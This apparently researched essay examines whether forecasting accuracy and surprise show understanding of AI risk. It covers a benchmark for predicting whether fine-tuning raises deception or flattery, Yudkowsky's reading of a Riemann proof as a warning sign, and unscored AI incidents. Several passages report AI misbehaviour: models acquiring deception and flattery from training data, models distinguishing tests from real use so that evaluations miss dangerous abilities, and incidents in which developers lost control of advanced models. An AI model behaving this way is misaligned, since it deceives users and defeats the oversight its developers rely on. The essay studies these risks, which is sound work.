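Outsiders' surprise is also weak evidence that developers were surprised, since developers may have known about a result for months. Nor does a lack of surprise show understanding. Someone who expects training to have strange effects won't be surprised by any particular one, but may be unable to say which will occur or how to prevent it.

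### Predicting misbehaviour from training data

Predicting a model's behaviour before training it is a more direct test of understanding. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, AlignmentForecastBench, with more than 5,000 questions. Each asks whether a particular kind of misbehaviour will become more common if a developer gives a particular model extra training on a particular dataset. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Ten of the datasets have a narrow flaw, and six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from ordinary training data, and in most of them bad examples make up 10% to 50% of the total.

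To determine the outcomes, Chen and colleagues trained the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour, asking each question 20 times. In one question, a user wants approval for putting their entire savings into high-risk investments. Three answers suggest a more balanced approach and one praises the plan. The outcome counts as "yes" if training made the model choose bad answers significantly more often, and if the increase was larger than harmless training usually causes.

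The final test used 426 cases involving the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasting systems had not learned from. About 22% of the outcomes were "yes". One of the measures was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% and 20% to two cases that turn out "yes", and 30% and 10% to two that turn out "no". She ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so her AUROC is 0.75. Dividing all her forecasts by ten would leave it at 0.75, so a good AUROC doesn't show that her probabilities are calibrated. The Brier score does take calibration into account.

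Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly. Chen and colleagues tried 17 and found AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. Models that forecast how training would affect them scored 0.45.

In the best system, an AI agent searched the dataset for harmful patterns and wrote a report. A model then rated how consistently the data pushed towards the misbehaviour in question, and how strongly they pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combined these two ratings with how often that misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model being trained already chose bad answers.

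| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, an open-weight model, asked directly | 0.55 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers as the best system | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Best system | 0.80 | 0.134 |
| The same 22% for every case | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The last row is a baseline, the Brier score of a forecaster who knows only how often training goes wrong (0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17). The best system's score is about a fifth lower. Given the same information, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that its Brier score was worse than the baseline.

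Even the best system would be a weak safety check on its own. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, it was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both, and 22% of real cases go wrong, about one in nine of the cases it clears would still go wrong.

The outcomes are also only a rough measure of misbehaviour, because choosing a bad answer from a list is different from volunteering one in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their system to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and then trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice measure, training on the filtered data added less misbehaviour than training on the unfiltered data. But in simulated conversations with one of the models, GPT-4.1, the concern score rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, a difference that could easily be due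 to chance.

Each question also names the misbehaviour to look for, so the benchmark can't show whether a system would foresee an entirely new kind, like the one in the emergent misalignment survey. It doesn't cover training by trial and error, or datasets with more than about 1,000 examples. Within these limits, it supports the argument from poor understanding better than surprising mathematics scores do, because it tests predictions of behaviour. But the forecasters were all AI systems, so their low scores don't show how well experienced researchers would do.

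### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

Yudkowsky regards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a serious warning. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he calls it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". After earlier results, he thought, one could still reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He argues that the methods behind the proof should work on anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI itself. He compares the situation to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might reach that level, and nobody can predict when.

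This warning doesn't depend on surprise. Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that he had already reacted to such news in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2015, as parts of it became obvious or more likely to him. He sees the proof as evidence of a danger he already expected.

Naming a sign in advance guards against hindsight bias, but it doesn't show how reliable the sign is. *Understanding AI* attributes the Riemann hypothesis's symbolic status partly to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. The scenario connects the proof with danger but doesn't estimate how often the two go together.

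To judge whether the proof is a warning, an observer has to compare its probability if AI is close to improving itself with its probability if AI is not. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is close. In the table below, the proof has the same overall probability in both rows.

| Chance of the proof in 2026 if AI is close | Chance if it is not | Surprisal (bits) | Later belief that AI is close |
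|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.2 | 71% |
| 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.2 | 24% |

The surprisal is the same in both rows, but the proof is a strong warning in the first and a very weak one in the second. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the first row, and his critics' views are closer to the second. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. An AI that can solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is safer from AI than mathematics because physics ultimately relies on experiments. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

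These doubts don't fully answer Yudkowsky, who is mainly worried about AI research. That work involves a lot of code and mathematical optimisation, where the critics accept that AI is strong. Even *Understanding AI* says the breakthrough might foreshadow faster progress in AI, though nobody knows. But AI research also requires judgment about which experiments to run, and METR found that models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. The dispute therefore depends on how much of AI research can be checked automatically, which the nine-year error in the Metaculus forecast doesn't measure.

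### Forecasting accuracy and beliefs about risk

The 2022 tournament provided a way to check whether the people least surprised by events hold distinctive views about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The lack of a statistically significant correlation between forecasting accuracy and concern about AI undermines the argument that everyone should be calm, or alarmed, because the best forecasters are. It doesn't show that both views are equally reasonable, because nobody yet knows what will happen by 2100. The study could also have missed a weak correlation, since with about 169 people a correlation has to be roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant. And many of the questions were about subjects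 like hydrogen prices, where accuracy may have little to do with judging AI.

On the AI questions alone, the experts had been less surprised than the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were also more pessimistic, especially about AI's long-run threat. But four related outcomes are weak grounds for preferring the experts' views on extinction, because people who expect rapid progress in their field could get all four right without any special insight into its dangers.

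The laboratory study gives little reason to prefer the best forecasters' views either. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. But the middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so the most accurate forecasters disagreed with each other far more than their median differed from the overall median.

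The AI Digest respondents forecast several benchmarks very accurately, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media posts, so the combination of accuracy and worry may only reflect who reads AI Digest.

### Incidents that nobody can score

For most AI incidents, nobody wrote down a probability beforehand. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions. An analyst can count these cases but can't calculate their surprisal. If she asked people now how likely an incident had seemed, hindsight could bias their answers, which would also depend on how narrowly she described the incident.

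The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, but the survey closed before several cybersecurity incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of advanced models. One person involved was sure that the incidents would have influenced the answers. The survey can still serve as a baseline for measuring later changes in opinion.

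Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. Bengio and colleagues draw on AI companies' security analyses for evidence that attackers use AI, and warn that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited. Suppose 200 incidents happen in each of two years, and companies disclose 5% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. The public count rises from 10 to 40. A forecaster who expected 10 again would be very surprised, even if AI had become no more dangerous.

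Safety tests avoid some of these problems, because people can forecast the results. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. A forecast that a model will pass its tests can come true even if the model later causes harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of the LEAP panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panellists estimated the financial losses from cybercrime and the chances of a harmful AI event, of large economies sliding into authoritarianism, and of a major government restricting the release of a model. For many questions, they also gave forecasts under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. Cybercrime losses may be the easiest of these to score regularly, because people can estimate them every year, while a forecast of a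 rare disaster may take decades to resolve.
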